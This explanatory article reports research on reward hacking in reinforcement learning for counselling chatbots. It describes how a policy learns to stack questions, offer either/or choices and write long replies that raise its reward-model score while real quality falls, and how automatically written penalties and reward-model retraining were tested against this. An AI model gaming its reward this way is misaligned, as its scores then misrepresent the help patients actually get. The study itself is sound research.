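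The policy trained on the reward model alone wrote longer replies, and their length, rather than the questions, could account for most of its falling score. Baldo and colleagues used a version of MindEval whose judge must lower its ratings if more than a tenth of the counsellor's messages exceed four sentences. When Pombal and colleagues introduced this rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 3.83 to 3.21, with the largest drop in natural communication, from 3.11 to 2.05. Telling the model to keep to four sentences brought the average back up to 3.69.

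A limit on length is reasonable in counselling. One psychologist who reviewed MindEval conversations complained of having to reread long messages several times to follow them. The benchmark result is therefore good evidence that the replies became worse in a way that matters to patients, but it doesn't show how much harm the questions did.

Models also did all the grading. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patient in the benchmark and judged the conversations. Two other judges rated the same conversations and also preferred the penalized policy, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with GLM's 0.45. Favoritism by one judge is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lead, although GLM still played the patient.

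Pombal and colleagues had checked a Claude judge against four psychologists. Its rankings correlated with their average at 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the psychologists' correlations with one another ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. The judge therefore agreed with the psychologists about as much as they agreed with one another, but agreement was low in both cases. The check did not cover GLM or the length rule.

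The method also helped with short stories, where the final benchmark score was 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without. One of the penalties, for excessive length, took effect at step 25, lapsed, and had to be reinstated at step 45.

### Up to four replies to a simulated patient

Baldo and colleagues then tested whether training on several turns would prevent these habits. When the policy continues its own conversation, its earlier replies become part of the reward model's input, so the reward model might give repetitive replies lower scores.

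Each training conversation began with one from the private collection. The policy replied, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash wrote the patient's next message, and the exchange continued for up to four policy replies. The reward model scored each reply given everything before it. The reward for the conversation was the mean of these scores, less 0.5 for each different habit when the penalties were in use:

reward = mean score of the replies − 0.5 × number of different habits found

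Suppose four replies score 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, three of them stack questions, and one offers an either/or choice. The mean is 1.0, and subtracting 0.5 for each of the two habits leaves 0. The penalty for stacked questions would be the same if only one reply had them, so this formula does not discourage repeating a habit within a conversation.

The results resembled those from single replies. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward score kept rising. With penalties added, the MindEval score stayed high. The proposer wrote 13 penalties, which again included penalties for stacked questions and either/or choices, as well as one for formulaic closing questions such as "Anything else you'd like to go over before we wrap?"

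### Why the reward must have come from individual replies

Averaging the scores, rather than summing them, left little incentive to add turns. An extra reply could still raise the average by scoring above it, but the limit of four replies restricted how far the policy could exploit this. The penalties also slightly discouraged extra replies, since each one was another chance to trigger a penalty. Nor was the reward model trained to predict whether the patient would write again. Of the three routes to more turns described earlier, the one that remains is a preference for the questions themselves, which raised the scores of individual replies.

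The single-reply experiment supports this conclusion more directly. Each training episode ended with the policy's reply, before any patient could answer, so a question could not increase the reward by prolonging the conversation. The policy still learned to put several questions in one reply.

It is less certain why the reward model scored these replies highly. It might have rewarded the questions or something that usually came with them, such as a long summary of the patient's feelings. Scoring the same replies without the last question would help to separate the two. It is also unclear whether the psychologists preferred replies with several questions or the reward model exaggerated a milder preference. Outsiders can't check this because the comparisons and conversations are private.

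### Questions that belong in counselling

A psychologist could have good reasons to prefer a reply that asks a question. *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* reports a comparison covering 7,669 utterances, in which human therapists asked questions more than half the time, while a language model without special instructions rarely did.

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots the same scripted messages from two fictional clients. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and the chatbots 3.4 times, even though the therapists wrote less than a third as many words.

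Questions also seem to help clients open up a little. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,573 real therapy sessions and found that clients disclosed slightly more after a therapist had explored their experience with questions or prompts (standardized coefficient 0.086). The study was observational, so therapists may have asked more when clients were already willing to talk.

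The penalties changed the number and form of the policy's questions but mostly did not remove them. In all four published comparisons, the penalized policy still ended its reply with a question. One of these questions even offered two options, asking whether a couple's ice cream stop had been a special place or a spontaneous choice.

Too many options can burden a patient in counselling. One of the psychologists who reviewed MindEval conversations criticized a reply that gave a severely depressed patient four options, which might leave the patient unable to choose. An either/or question is less of a burden, but it can also steer a patient toward an interpretation the counsellor has already chosen.

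Preferences outside counselling may differ. When Borah and colleagues asked 50 people to compare replies to a range of messages, the participants most often preferred a direct answer over a reply that asked a question. They were more open to questions when someone wanted advice or help with creative work. A reward model trained on counselling comparisons could therefore encourage questions that users of a general assistant would find unnecessary.

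### Retraining the reward model

A developer might use the penalties to correct the reward model, since they identify what it gets wrong. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new training pairs from replies the policy wrote during training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and had an original reward score above the 75th percentile. The rejected reply answered the same prompt and triggered at least one penalty.

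They added these pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before. When they trained a policy on its scores alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

The proposer wrote 15 penalties in a run with the new reward model. Baldo and colleagues describe most of these as different from the original ones and conclude that a policy is likely to find new exploits after developers correct the old ones. Some of the new penalties do describe new behavior, including one for replies as short as "Night." or "Talk soon." that end a conversation without any warmth. Most of the original penalties were for extra length, so the new pairs may have trained the reward model to favor brevity too much.

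But the list again included stacked questions, multiple-choice questions, and restating the patient's words before asking something, so the retraining evidently had not removed these habits. The nearly unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether it had weakened them, because a test set of ordinary comparisons may contain few pairs that differ mainly in such habits.

The new pairs may also have been too easy. The original reward model had already given every preferred reply a high score. If the rejected replies' scores had been spread evenly across the range, that model would have ranked about 88% of the pairs correctly. The true share is probably lower, because the model gave higher scores to replies with the habits. Pairs in which it had scored the flawed reply higher would have tested the remedy better.

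The labels for the new pairs came from the penalties and the old scores, not from new judgments by psychologists. According to *CARE* (2026), the standard remedy for an exploited reward model is to collect fresh human feedback periodically, which is slow and expensive. The cheaper substitute tested here failed, but the experiment doesn't show how well new judgments from psychologists would have worked.

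### Whether conversations became longer

The study can't show whether the habits led to longer conversations. In training, the exchange stopped after one reply or at most four, and every benchmark conversation had ten turns, counting both the patient's and the counsellor's messages, so a question couldn't make a patient leave early or stay longer.

The penalties could make conversations shorter or longer. A closing question may add a turn, but a counsellor who asks about sleep, appetite and work in one message may need two fewer turns than one who asks about them separately. A penalty for stacked questions could therefore make each reply easier to answer but the conversation longer. To find out, researchers would have to let patients decide when to stop, and compare the number of turns with and without the penalties at the same quality of care.
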